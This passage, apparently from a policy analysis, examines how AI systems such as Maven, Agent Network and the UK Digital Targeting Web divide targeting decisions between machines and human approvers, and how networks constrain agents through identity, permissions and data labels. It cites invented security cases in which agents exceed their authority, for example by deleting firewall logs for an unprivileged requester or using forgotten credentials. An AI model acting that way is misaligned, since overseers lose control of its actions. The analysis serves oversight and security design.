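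Army leaders want units to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people split these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If one officer had to approve all 1,000, that officer would have 3.6 seconds for each.

The numbers were much larger in the Iran war. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven. But IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* also quotes Caine as saying that the operation followed "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against those targets, so staff had found and studied many of them long before the first day. The total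 also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were within reach, which software can't change.

Later figures relate more directly to Maven's own role. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that defence officials credit it with helping to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a companion data platform had "enabled" strikes on more than 13,000 targets (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). "Enabled" could mean that the software found the target, or only that it displayed the nearest aircraft.

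Stanley later told a conference that the 13,000 strikes took 38 days, or about 340 a day. This is consistent with the 300 to 500 a day that *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) gives for the campaign after three weeks. The daily rate was far below the first day's, as one would expect once forces had struck the prepared targets and had to find new ones.

The claims about speed also refer to different things. Stanley testified that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds", but also that the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region fell from weeks to hours. Whitworth describes an exercise in which the time from sensing a target to engaging it fell from hours to minutes. All three may be accurate, since a search that takes seconds can be one part of a process that takes hours. The "seconds" figure is therefore not evidence that a strike goes from detection to approval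 that fast.

All these numbers measure how much work the system gets through. They would be just as high if some of the targets were wrong. If 1 per cent of the 13,000 were mistaken, that would be 130 strikes on the wrong thing, and at 5 per cent it would be 650. The real share is unknown, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Pigman how Maven had performed. According to media reports, the first day's total includes a strike on a school in Minab.

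A count of targets does not measure military success either, because a radar and a parked truck each add one to the total. Caine gave a better measure of results ten days into the war, when he said that Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent and its drone attacks by 83 per cent. The strikes probably explain much of that fall, though Iran may also have been saving missiles. Nobody has published an estimate of how much smaller the fall would have been without Maven. Manson pointed out in April that, despite the huge number of strikes, the United States had not yet achieved its stated aims.

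### How far approval reaches

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave the official position in March 2026 when he said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He said the same about what not to shoot and when to shoot.

Manson's reporting is compatible with this, but it also shows how much the steps before the final decision can change. When she visited Maven's developers and users in 2023 and 2024, their diagram of the process showed six points where a person took part. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at another, a person was becoming a supervisor. People still made the final decision to strike. The diagram predates much of the work on language models, so computers may have taken over more of the process since then.

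Palantir's software can also automate what happens after approval. *Special Report* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, describes a configuration of the company's underlying platform in which, once a person approves a target, the system connects the firing circuit from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved and passed on targets by phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in the UK, said a human stays in the loop but the system can adapt, within the law, to how far a military "wants to automate targeting".

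This still requires a person to act, but it makes that one act more consequential. If approving the target starts everything else, the officer must choose the weapon and timing and assess the expected civilian harm beforehand, or leave these decisions to software. Someone who taps "approve" on a phone without realising this could repeat the mistake of the Patriot officer whose order fired a missile in 2003.

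In another example that Palantir gave Janes, the platform sends a message over Link 16, a military data link, directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot then only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. This keeps a second person involved, but the pilot may know little about the target beyond what the message contains. Both examples describe what Palantir's platform can do for its customers, some of them European, and are not evidence that US forces use Maven this way.

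Machines have also taken on more of the work of producing and distributing intelligence. In June 2025 Whitworth, who then led the NGA, said that the agency was distributing intelligence products that were "100 percent machine-generated" and that no human hands had touched (Breaking Defense, *'No human hands'*). Each product carries a label showing whether software analysed the image or only sent out the result. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. He also said that in targeting, a human may still need to double-check the model.

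The label deals with part of the problem. Suppose an officer sees a yellow box around the truck and finds an NGA report that also describes a launcher there. The two look like separate evidence, but both could come from the same model's analysis of the same image. To notice this, the officer would need to know that a machine was involved and which model and image each one came from.

### Is Maven a weapon?

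General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it was helping Ukraine, agreed wholeheartedly with Manson that Maven is a weapons system. He added that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who approved Project Maven, told Manson that he wanted both "autonomy at rest", meaning software that identifies targets and pairs them with weapons, and "autonomy on the move" in drones and other robots.

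CSET and Probasco instead classify Maven as a decision support system. This fits because people select targets and order strikes through it, and because much of its daily use has little to do with strikes. The Marines, for example, now file routine situation reports through a Maven application, which does not need to be tested like a weapon.

Donahue's view makes more sense if it is limited to Maven's targeting functions. A faulty range table can send a shell into a village, so armies have reason to test it as part of the gun. A faulty detection model can do the same damage through many guns at once. The Pentagon could apply weapon-style testing to the models that detect targets and rank strike assets, but not to the reporting forms. This testing would not make Maven an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, because a person still has to order the engagement.

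### Maven under the three tests

The tests of formal authority, default and influence give different answers for different choices.

| Choice | Formal authority: may Maven make it alone? | Default: does Maven's answer stand if no person acts? | Influence: does Maven's output settle what people choose from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects to flag | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What a flagged object is | No | No | Partly |
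| How to rank the weapons | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Which weapon to use | No | No | Partly |
| Whether to strike | No | No | Partly |

Under the first two tests, Maven does not decide whether to strike. It has no authority to order a strike, and in the publicly described workflow, no strike happens unless a person acts. Both would still be true if a person's approval fired the weapon directly, but not if strikes went ahead unless a person vetoed them in time.

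Maven decides which objects to flag, and people are much less able to correct its omissions than its false alarms. An analyst who doubts one of the yellow boxes Maven draws around flagged objects can open the video and see that the supposed launcher is a tractor, but nothing prompts the analyst to look for objects Maven missed. A missed launcher may escape, but if Maven misses a family near a launcher, an officer may see a confirmed launcher with nobody near it and approve a strike that the family's presence would have ruled out.

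Maven's influence on the final decision also depends on how much time the officer has, even when the software and the officer's formal authority stay the same. An officer with an hour to spare can open the original images, ask for another drone flight and reject the top-ranked weapon. Maven is then close to the search aid in the earlier example. If the officer has only a few seconds, they can do little except accept or refuse what is on the screen, and Maven is much more like the agent that nominates a single target.

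Manson's sources told her that Maven tags every piece of data so that investigators can trace it later. If so, the Pentagon may already have the records to work out how long approving officers looked at each target in Iran, which sources they opened and how often they rejected a target.

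## What role do targeting networks give to machines?

Beyond single platforms such as Maven, several armed forces aim to connect all their sensors, headquarters and weapons so that whoever is best placed can engage a target, no matter who found it. How much people still decide in such a network depends on which steps between sensor and weapon its designers assign to software.

### From chains to networks

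In a fixed chain, one sensor serves one weapon, much as in a Patriot battery in 2003. Such a chain is quick, and everyone knows who is responsible for each step. But if the radar breaks, the launcher can't aim, even if another radar nearby can detect the target. This kind of isolation also contributed to the loss of the Tornado.

A targeting network can link any suitable sensor to any suitable effector. POST gives an invented example for Britain's Digital Targeting Web. A ground radar detects what may be an enemy tank, and the network informs a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. Once the drone confirms the tank's position, the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby, which could be another tank, an armed drone or artillery.

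This freedom creates a lot of work. Suppose a brigade has 20 sensors and 30 weapons. It could pair them in 600 ways against one target, and in 30,000 ways against 50 targets. Spending ten seconds on each of the 30,000 would take more than 83 hours. An experienced officer would dismiss most pairings at a glance, for example because the artillery is out of range. But the list changes whenever something moves, fires or runs low on fuel, and a drone sent to check one target is no longer available for the next. Software therefore has to do at least the first sorting, with methods like the assignment formula described earlier.

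Tollast and colleagues note that the British planners want to match sensors, as well as weapons, to targets automatically, which an enemy could exploit by transmitting false signals that draw drones away from real targets. They also describe how the network could close a kill chain in seconds without human involvement. A drone would investigate something a satellite had detected and send the coordinates straight to an artillery unit.

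### Can a British "decider" be software?

The UK government announced the Digital Targeting Web in 2025. Defence minister Luke Pollard called it an "interconnected ecosystem of systems, processes, and capabilities" (quoted in Allison, 2026).

Official descriptions differ on who or what the deciders are. POST describes the web as decision support for human operators, and in its example of drones attacking an island base, the deciders are explicitly people. In the tank example, the system does the matching, and the example ends before anyone orders the shot. *Building the Digital Targeting Web*, a case study from Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, lists under "Deciders" a prototype in which staff worked in partnership with many AI agents.

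Tollast and colleagues found a blunter statement on slides that the ministry's targeting office showed to industry in March 2026, which listed "automation by default, human by exception" as one of its strategic principles. This is sensible for copying files between networks. If it were applied to strikes, software would do each step unless someone had a reason to involve a person, which is hard to reconcile with the official policy of "context-appropriate human involvement". The people who will use the web disagree about how far automation will change their jobs.

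Policy may be shifting too. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June, citing the Financial Times, that UK defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. According to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, Pollard has since told Parliament that humans must remain involved when forces use weapons that detect, select and engage targets. The two reports are compatible, because a person can be involved without choosing the target.

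In its 2026 challenge book, the UK Ministry of Defence asks industry for software that identifies targets automatically from all available sources, presents them to users without being asked, and helps plan what to do about them. In one of the book's scenarios, machine learning ranks the targets by risk and mission objectives, and human operators then validate the output. One requirement is that humans "remain in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means that humans assist and do not decide. The Ministry presumably meant that the AI should do the augmenting, but a company building the approval screen would need to know which meaning is intended.

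In the same scenario, AI sends drones to new places as the situation changes, with no mention of anyone approving the move. Dstl has demonstrated such algorithms at a NATO exercise. They create sensor tasks and allocate them as targets appear or aircraft become free. If these algorithms run without an approval step, they hold a decision right over sensors by both the formal and the default tests. Sensors are a reasonable place to start, since moving a drone doesn't kill anyone. But if the drone watching the farmhouse leaves to look for a second launcher, the officer who later approves the strike has no current view of the yard.

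The ministry also wants suppliers to "assume automation; prove trust", with records that nobody can alter and software that can explain its output. The web's core team went further on its slides, which included the principle that assurance, legal checks, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues object that safeguards are extra steps and so inherently slow a process. Safeguards do take longer than having none, but automating today's manual checks could save time, because a program can search a no-strike list faster than a clerk can. The principle becomes dangerous when someone concludes that it requires dropping a check that can't be automated, such as a commander's judgement of whether civilian harm would be excessive.

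### How far the British network has got

The government promised a first version in 2026 and the full web in 2027. Allison reports that planners' early priorities were computer platforms that forces can take on deployment and links to existing RAF and Royal Navy data projects. These move data between people and machines but make no decisions, so the first version will probably show little about how the full web will divide decisions between them.

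Other parts of the decider software are further along. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that in January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies for four-year contracts under Asgard, the Army's project for finding and striking targets at longer range. The contracts cover the "Decide" part of the sequence. The Army tried an Asgard prototype in Estonia in 2025.

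RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, a 2025 commentary from the London defence institute where Tollast and colleagues also work, criticised the web for having no end state and no measurable outcomes. Officials could show only that forces were "more" integrated than before. The command leading the work had limited power to make the Army, Navy and RAF cooperate, and the ministry did not fully know what computer systems it already owned. Funding has since become clearer. *DefTech and the DIP*, a summary of the 2026 defence investment plan by the trade association techUK, lists £740 million for the web until 2030, plus £1.8 billion for the underlying data infrastructure, which has a history of delays.

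By November 2026, RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* judged that the ministry had laid strong foundations but that gaps remained. Its recommendations included publishing the web's technical standards and testing the connections at a realistic scale. The 2025 commentary had suggested that such a test could take place at NATO's next big multinational exercise, Steadfast Defender 2027.

### CJADC2 and Agent Network

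The American equivalent is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, which aims to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the US services and allies. It too is a set of connected capabilities, including Maven, and it has had a similar problem with measurement. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2 spending or track progress towards its goals.

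The Pentagon has since added AI agents, launching Agent Network on 25 June 2026 with three regional commands, covering the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. According to the US Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department also says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

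Like the DASH figures, the "seconds" leave out the time a commander needs to read the options. The agents could also still influence the commander's choice, even if the promise about selection is kept. If they find 40 possible launchers and offer the commander three, their influence depends largely on whether the commander can still see the other 37.

MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists "predictive targeting" among the network's first uses. That could mean forecasting where a launcher will drive next or who will become a threat. A wrong forecast about a person could put someone innocent on a target list, whereas an error about the launcher wastes a drone flight. The article also describes the humans as having "supervisory roles", which sounds closer to being on the loop than the announcement's assurance that commanders "remain in charge of every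 decision" does.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, former head of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that a language model can do only a limited amount of computing for each word or word fragment it processes. He reasons that if a task needs more, the model must sometimes make things up. But an agent can hand the hard calculation to an ordinary program, such as one that solves weapon–target assignments, so the limit applies to the model's own answers and not to everything the agent can do.

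A defence intelligence security official outside the project raised the other doubt, telling Defense One that many Pentagon offices were starting to use agents and letting people build their own. The official called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and expected governing them all to be nearly impossible. Better models won't solve this problem, and it will probably get worse as models become cheaper and more people build agents.

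Agent Network's progress since June is hard to judge. In October, Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) still described the project as developing and testing agents. The launch therefore suggests that the Pentagon has chosen suppliers and a purpose, but it is weaker evidence that commanders rely on the agents in operations.

### A gate in the structure

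A proposed Brazilian system builds the limit on machines into its architecture, whereas the American limit is a sentence in an announcement. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Brazil's three armed forces in which a coordinating agent takes a request from a commander or analyst and breaks it into smaller tasks. It gives each task to a specialised agent that can use only certain data and tools. The specialised agents return recommendations with supporting evidence. If a recommendation could affect operational systems or weapons, the process stops at a human-approval gate until a person authorises the next step.

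The agents' freedom also depends on the task. For administrative tasks such as comparing maintenance costs, they can search and compile non-sensitive data fairly freely. At the theatre level, they can propose courses of action, which the commander must approve. At the tactical level, where data may arrive in real time, they can only send alerts and make suggestions. The design excludes agents that carry out physical or other attacks by themselves.

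A gate like this settles the default test, because nothing reaches a weapon if nobody acts. It is also harder to remove quietly than a promise. But a software gate may be only a setting that an administrator switches off on a busy night, unless the agents also lack the access needed to send an order themselves.

The gate has much less effect on the agents' influence, because by the time a recommendation reaches it, they have already merged the reports, estimated the threat and ranked the targets. Braga and colleagues try to address this by requiring evidence that a person can trace to its source. They also propose measuring how often people overrule the agents and how long approval takes. The two figures are most useful together. A 1 per cent rejection rate may mean the agents are very good if officers study each recommendation for ten minutes, but it may mean the gate has no effect if they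 spend only four seconds on each.

All of this is a proposal, and nobody has reported building a prototype. Braga and colleagues themselves note that agents become less reliable as tasks get longer, so tests still need to show that the design's agents can work through a real air defence problem without going wrong.

### Where the designs differ

| | Digital Targeting Web | Agent Network | Brazilian proposal |
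|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | New sensor data | Continuous scanning by agents | Usually a person's request |
| How options appear | Targets in order of priority, with matching weapons | "Clearly presented options" | Options in order of priority, with evidence |
| Where a person approves | After software has ranked the targets | At the selection of a target and at the strike | Before any effect on operational systems or weapons |
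| If communications fail | Units work with local data and synchronise later | Not specified | Not specified, but nothing passes the gate without approval |

An officer who asks whether there is a launcher in the northern district knows what the answer covers. Agents that scan continuously have the advantage of being able to find a launcher in a district nobody thought to ask about, but they also decide what deserves a commander's attention. If a morning passes without an alert, the commander can't tell whether nothing happened or the agents judged that what happened didn't matter. The Brazilian design only partly avoids this problem, since its agents also monitor the situation and flag changes unprompted.

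A targeting network can rank the options it gives an officer or only list them. An unranked list leaves more of the choice to the officer, but only if it's short, so large networks need to sort their options. Sorting by time to strike, as with Maven, could favour hitting a truck while it is beside a farmhouse, whereas sorting by expected civilian harm would favour waiting until it reaches open road. Designers could show the best option under each criterion and let the officer choose between them.

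Requiring human approval early, as in the Palantir configuration where approving a target connects the firing circuit, can leave the choice of weapon and timing to software. If approval comes at the end, the officer sees the whole plan, but an aircraft may already be on its way, and refusing starts to feel harder. A force could require approval at both points, but it would lose some of the speed it built the network to gain.

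Gates can also change over time. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the US Army's cyber command decides task by task what its agents may do without a human check. The agents help to run, defend and attack computer networks. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that a human was still in the loop for all the agents' work, and that staff would give the agents more freedom as they proved reliable. This is a sensible way to learn what agents can do, but a description of the gates can soon go out of date, and an agent that has done well on routine tasks may still fail on a rare one.

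If a network needs human approval to act, an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming its communications link. A network that continues under its last orders can keep firing, but the jamming then removes human control. Semafor reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. A force can also pass authority to a person closer to the fighting. Tollast and colleagues think a large war would require this anyway, because ministers and senior officers couldn't follow hundreds of strikes a day over unreliable links. A human would still make the decision, but that junior officer may have less information and no legal adviser nearby.

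War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* argues for letting agents continue when they lose contact. Its author, a military officer by training, wants commanders to explain their intent to agents as they would to subordinates, and to build trust by watching how the agents perform when cut off. His own experience comes from running dozens of agents on home computers that search around the clock for underpriced AI hardware. A bad purchase costs some money, so this experience is weak evidence for giving agents the same freedom with weapons. But any force that plans to leave agents running without contact should test them that way first.

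In the challenge book, the British ministry treats lost communications mainly as a problem of moving data. It wants the web to degrade gradually and keep the most important functions going. A unit that loses its link should store its sensor data and send it once the link returns, but by then the data may be out of date. If the missile truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour, an hour-old position could be wrong by up to 40 kilometres, and the truck could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. Software that confuses the time a report arrived with the time of the detection would aim at an empty field, or at someone else who has since parked there. This makes the book's technical question of how to keep a common time reference across the web important. Approvals also need expiry times, because the child may walk into the yard after an officer approves a strike but before the approval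 reaches the weapon.

### What a network gains and what it risks

The case for networks rests on choice, resilience and speed. A commander with several possible weapons can pick one that does less harm, or jam a launcher instead of bombing it. A network can also survive losses that would break a single chain. Suppose that on a given day each sensor has an 80 per cent chance of working and each weapon a 60 per cent chance. A single fixed chain then works 48 per cent of the time. With three separate chains, at least one works about 86 per cent of the time. If any of the three sensors can serve any of the three weapons, the chance rises to about 93 per cent, because a working sensor can still be used when its own weapon fails.

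But every route through the network depends on the shared software or data link that connects its parts. If that connection fails more than about 7 per cent of the time, the network in this example becomes less reliable than three separate chains. This is why the British planners want multiple routes and local copies of data.

POST cites a figure from Ukraine's digital ministry that DELTA, a battle-management network, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. Like the totals for Maven, this figure doesn't show how many of those strikes needed the network.

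A network also spreads mistakes. If a radar labels a tractor as a launcher, the label misleads one battery in a fixed chain, but in a network it goes to every headquarters, and a second unit may treat it as confirmation. A network can reduce errors too, as it might have done for the Tornado, but only if the second identification comes from a different sensor or model and people can see that it does.

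Before a strike, staff now talk to each other and catch some conflicts that matching software could miss. Tollast and colleagues give the example of a mobile phone mast that the enemy uses to control drones. It might look like a good target, but friendly troops or civilians may also depend on it. Faster networks could reduce or even eliminate this liaison work. Someone would then have to enter that dependence into the system and keep the information up to date.

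The British ministry wants to pass targeting data directly to an ally's weapon. A British sensor and a Polish gun, for example, could then form one kill chain under two sets of national rules, so the design has to specify which country's officer must approve a strike. Tollast and colleagues warn that keeping allied systems separate also carries risks, since allies could waste scarce missiles by hitting the same target twice, or one could strike a site that another had already marked as too dangerous for civilians.

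NATO uses a version of Maven, so Palantir supplies both the alliance's targeting platform and the main American one. Agent Network also builds on Palantir's command software. If a US headquarters and a NATO headquarters identify a vehicle the same way, they may be relying on the same model. NATO's published targeting doctrine, which dates from 2021, has commanders approve targets but does not specify how far software may filter and rank them beforehand.

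Dependence on one supplier also gives that company bargaining power. POST warns that relying on international technology companies can undermine national autonomy and create a security risk. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use showed that a disagreement with a supplier can affect a targeting system during a war. A language model is easier to replace than the platform that holds the data and connects the weapons.

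Britain plans to spread the work among many firms and build the web from parts that the ministry can swap. This should help, but RUSI's 2025 commentary pointed out that the ministry also expected industry to lead in setting technical standards. A company that shapes those standards can make its own products the easiest to connect, even if 25 others hold contracts.

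## How do networks limit what a machine may see, share and order?

A human-approval requirement is much stronger if the network also blocks the agent from the weapon's order channel. The agent then can't send an order through that channel, however badly it reasons, and nobody on duty has to remember the rule. Similar controls determine which sensor data an agent may read and what it may share with an ally.

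### An identity for every agent

To apply any of these limits, a network must identify the agent making a request. A non-person entity is a device, service or software agent with its own digital identity on a network. While an officer might log in with a smart card and a PIN, an agent signs its requests with a secret cryptographic key and holds a certificate that links the key to the agent's name.

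The Pentagon's chief information officer (DoD CIO) has military organisations start by issuing and revoking such credentials by hand. That is manageable for radars and servers, but a busy headquarters could start thousands of agents in a day, and each may exist for only a few minutes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other allied cyber agencies, recommends giving each agent its own keys and listing it in a registry with its authorised roles. The network should then refuse any agent that is not in the registry.

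Many people give an agent their own password as a shortcut. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that this destroys accountability. If an agent searches an intelligence database under an analyst's name, the log shows that the analyst opened files they never saw.

Giving an agent its own identity may still put it in the wrong category. Nextgov's *Federal zero trust faces challenges with AI agents* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that US federal identity rules group software agents with hardware and automated accounts, a category that was not designed for software that chooses its own intermediate goals. An administrator can list everything a printer will need to do, but it is much harder to do this for an agent that plans its own search.

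US agencies also lack a shared system for identifying AI agents. Douglas Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said in August 2026 that agents may need a digital birth certificate that every agency can recognise. His office planned to begin testing identity tools that autumn, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026).

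### Checking each request

Older networks mainly kept outsiders out and largely trusted whoever was inside. Under zero trust, the network checks every request, wherever it comes from. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) calls for continuous authentication (confirming who or what is asking) and authorisation (determining what it may do) for people, devices and applications.

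A network needs to recheck an agent's permissions after start-up, because circumstances change. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's invented cases, a customer-support agent keeps relying on the permissions it had at start-up, and an intruder who has taken over one of its components uses them to reach customers' accounts. A targeting agent with the same flaw could keep reading an ally's radar data after the ally had withdrawn permission.

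Attribute-based access control grants or refuses requests based on properties of the requester, the data and the situation. For example, a rule might let a US agent assigned to the launcher search read radar tracks only from the northern district and only while the operation is under way. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, wants access to depend also on a device's health, location and behaviour, and wants networks increasingly to respond to intrusions automatically. Such a response is also a machine decision, and a false alarm could cut off the drone feed that an officer is using to watch a farmhouse.

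Cossa described a conflict between zero trust, which gives each user as little access as possible, and agents, which are useful because they can work out for themselves how to reach an answer but need broad access to do so. He thinks a common identity system and fine-grained rules can reconcile the two. These should help, but someone still has to predict what access the agent will need.

Limits on action are easier to define. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests separating agents into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that the agent analysing images has no credentials for any weapon. To send an order, it would have to obtain someone else's credentials. NIST warns that agents may do this if they find forgotten credentials while pursuing a goal, so the separation also depends on removing credentials that are no longer needed.

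### Labels that travel with the data

A network can't enforce an access rule on a radar track unless it can determine how sensitive the track is. A data label provides this information in machine-readable form, stating the data's classification and who may receive it. NATO has two standards for labels, both dated 2017 in its list of technical standards. STANAG 4774 sets out how to write the label, and STANAG 4778 how to bind it to the data so that the two stay together. NATO's entry for the second, *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017), describes consistent binding as a necessary step towards trust between partners. Poland, for example, has little reason to share a track if the label could be lost when the track reaches an American server.

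Software compares a message's label with the recipient's clearance. It generally can't compare one label with another, according to Isode (2026), a company that sells such software. If the label follows another country's rules, the software first uses a prepared table to translate it into the local equivalent. Whoever writes that table decides how strictly one army protects another's secrets, and a mistake in it affects every message with that label.

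Coalitions need labels because people can't review every track in time. A 2013 US intelligence directive, as summarised by FAS, allows sharing with foreign governments when it is lawful, clearly in the national interest and for a specific purpose, generally for a limited period. But a CSIS paper on intelligence sharing (2025) found that US agencies often default to "not releasable to foreign nationals" even when the information reveals no highly sensitive sources or methods. Automation could make this worse, because software enforces a label exactly as written, whereas an officer who sees a needlessly strict one can telephone someone to get it changed. Rear Admiral Paul Stroude said data-centric security, which attaches protection to the data itself, is at the "top of our list" for Britain's Digital Targeting Web (DSEI Gateway News, *UK outlines key requirements for Digital Targeting Web*,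 2025).

### Software that helps decide what allies see

In the US system, foreign disclosure officers apply the rules on what the military may share with partners. An official quoted by AFCEA, a defence technology association, called them some of the hardest-working people in the effort to support Ukraine, in which they tried to release data before any person or machine had analysed it.

Maven now has a feature called Machine-Assisted Disclosure. According to CSIS, it tracks disclosure policy, processes requests, automatically sends releasable products to partner networks and includes a policy library that runs on a language model. If an officer has marked a report as releasable and Maven only sends it, the software carries out the officer's decision. If the software works out from the policy that the report is releasable and sends it unless someone objects, the machine has made the sharing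 decision by the default test. Relying on the library's summary of a long policy falls between these cases, because the model influences a decision that formally remains the officer's. The public description doesn't show how Maven divides these tasks between officers and software.

Sharing too much or too little can be a serious mistake. Nobody can reliably take back a secret once it has reached another country's network. If the software withholds a report that a family lives beside a missile truck, an allied unit could fire without knowing about them.

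The Pentagon is also testing AI at an earlier stage, when officials first classify information. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. Until now, specially designated officials have made these decisions. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon memo orders AI classification pilot within 180 days* gives the trial's deadline as early April 2027.

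The capability is explicitly linked to targeting. Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* reports that the Air Force wanted it to support joint all-domain command and control, because manual classification prevents the department from sharing data fast enough. Hundreds of officials classify information, many with outdated software, and the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

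Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* (2018) had already described a search for software that would help officials classify documents and would hide the parts a recipient shouldn't see. The 2026 memo goes further by planning one reference for the whole department. "Reference" could mean a catalogue of officials' rulings, which would leave the decisions with people, or a system that produces the rulings.

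Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could reduce both over-classification and under-classification, but could also misclassify information faster. An enemy might then obtain the misclassified information through an ally with weaker security. Wallin thinks human oversight "is going to have to persist forever". A shared reference makes that oversight more valuable, because one wrong ruling could mislabel every later document of the same kind.

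### One strike proposal, check by check

Suppose a Polish ground radar is tracking a vehicle, and the United States has intercepted a radio message suggesting that the vehicle is the missile truck. An agent at a US headquarters, working for an American intelligence officer, combines the radar track with the message and proposes a strike to a Polish artillery battery. The network makes the following checks.

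| Step | What the network checks | Who set the permission | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent connects | Its certificate, registry entry and the state of its server | US network administrators | Which agent connected, and for which officer |
| Agent requests the radar track | Its nationality and task, the track's label, and whether the operation is active | The Polish owner of the data | What Poland released, and when |
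| Agent reads the intercept | Its task and clearance, and the intercept's label | The US agency that owns the intercept | What the agent read |
| Agent creates a target nomination | Which label the combined product needs | US classification officials | Its sources and label |
| Agent sends the nomination | Whether the battery may receive everything in it | A US disclosure officer, or a rule the officer approved | What the US side released or removed |
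| Agent proposes the strike | Whether it may submit proposals to the battery; it has no access to the order channel | The Polish commander | The proposal as it arrived |
| Polish officer orders the strike | The officer's identity and authority to fire | The Polish chain of command | Who gave the order, and when |

The network at first refuses to send the nomination. *Security theory for data flow and access control* (2025) gives the general rule. Each person, unit or file has a label $L$ listing the data that may reach it, and data may move from $x$ to $y$ only if

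$$L(x) \subseteq L(y)$$

which means that everything on the first list must also be on the second. The nomination contains the radar track and the intercept, while the battery may receive only the track:

$$\{\text{track}, \text{intercept}\} \not\subseteq \{\text{track}\}$$

The disclosure officer could remove the intercept, but a strict reading of the rule would also require removing the word "launcher", because the agent inferred it from the intercept. The battery would then receive a proposal to shell an unidentified vehicle. More likely, the disclosure officer would authorise an exception and release the conclusion without the evidence. The Polish officer would learn that a second source supports the identification, but not what that source is or whether it is independent of the first.

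Even if every permission in this example were correct, the vehicle identified as a truck could still be a tractor. The records would show who ordered the strike, which agent made the identification, and who removed the evidence. To piece this together, an investigator would need logs from both countries and a common reference number linking them.

### Borrowed and delegated access

The American officer might have access to 200 data feeds, while the search needs only three. If the agent runs under the officer's account, it gets all 200. A safer design gives it only what both the officer's clearance and the task allow. In the NIST discussion paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to do this when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. The agent could request a fourth feed when it needs one, but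 NIST warns that people who receive too many such requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. Under one remedy in development, a person approves a plan in advance, and the agent interrupts only when it departs from that plan.

An agent can also have more access than the person using it, and so do things for that person that they aren't permitted to do themselves. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's cases, someone without administrator rights asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to. At a headquarters, a contractor without clearance for intercepts might ask an agent why a convoy is late and get an answer drawn from an intercept. To prevent this, the network has to check the person's permissions as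 well as the agent's.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. Nextgov recommends that each handover should leave a cryptographic record and carry fewer permissions than the last, and that revoking the first agent's access should cut off all the others within seconds. For example, the US agent might let a second agent read images of the northern district for an hour, but give it no access to intercepts or the Polish battery. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that no agent should be able to change its own privileges and that every delegation should have an expiry time.

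Expiry times on an agent's access matter most when the enemy is jamming communications, because an order withdrawing that access may never arrive. Short expiry times limit the damage from a compromised agent, but they can also cut off a sound agent in the middle of a battle.

However, narrow permissions don't stop mistakes from spreading. If the second agent wrongly reports a launcher in an image, the first can put that report in a nomination without either agent exceeding its permissions.

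### When the whole is more secret than its parts

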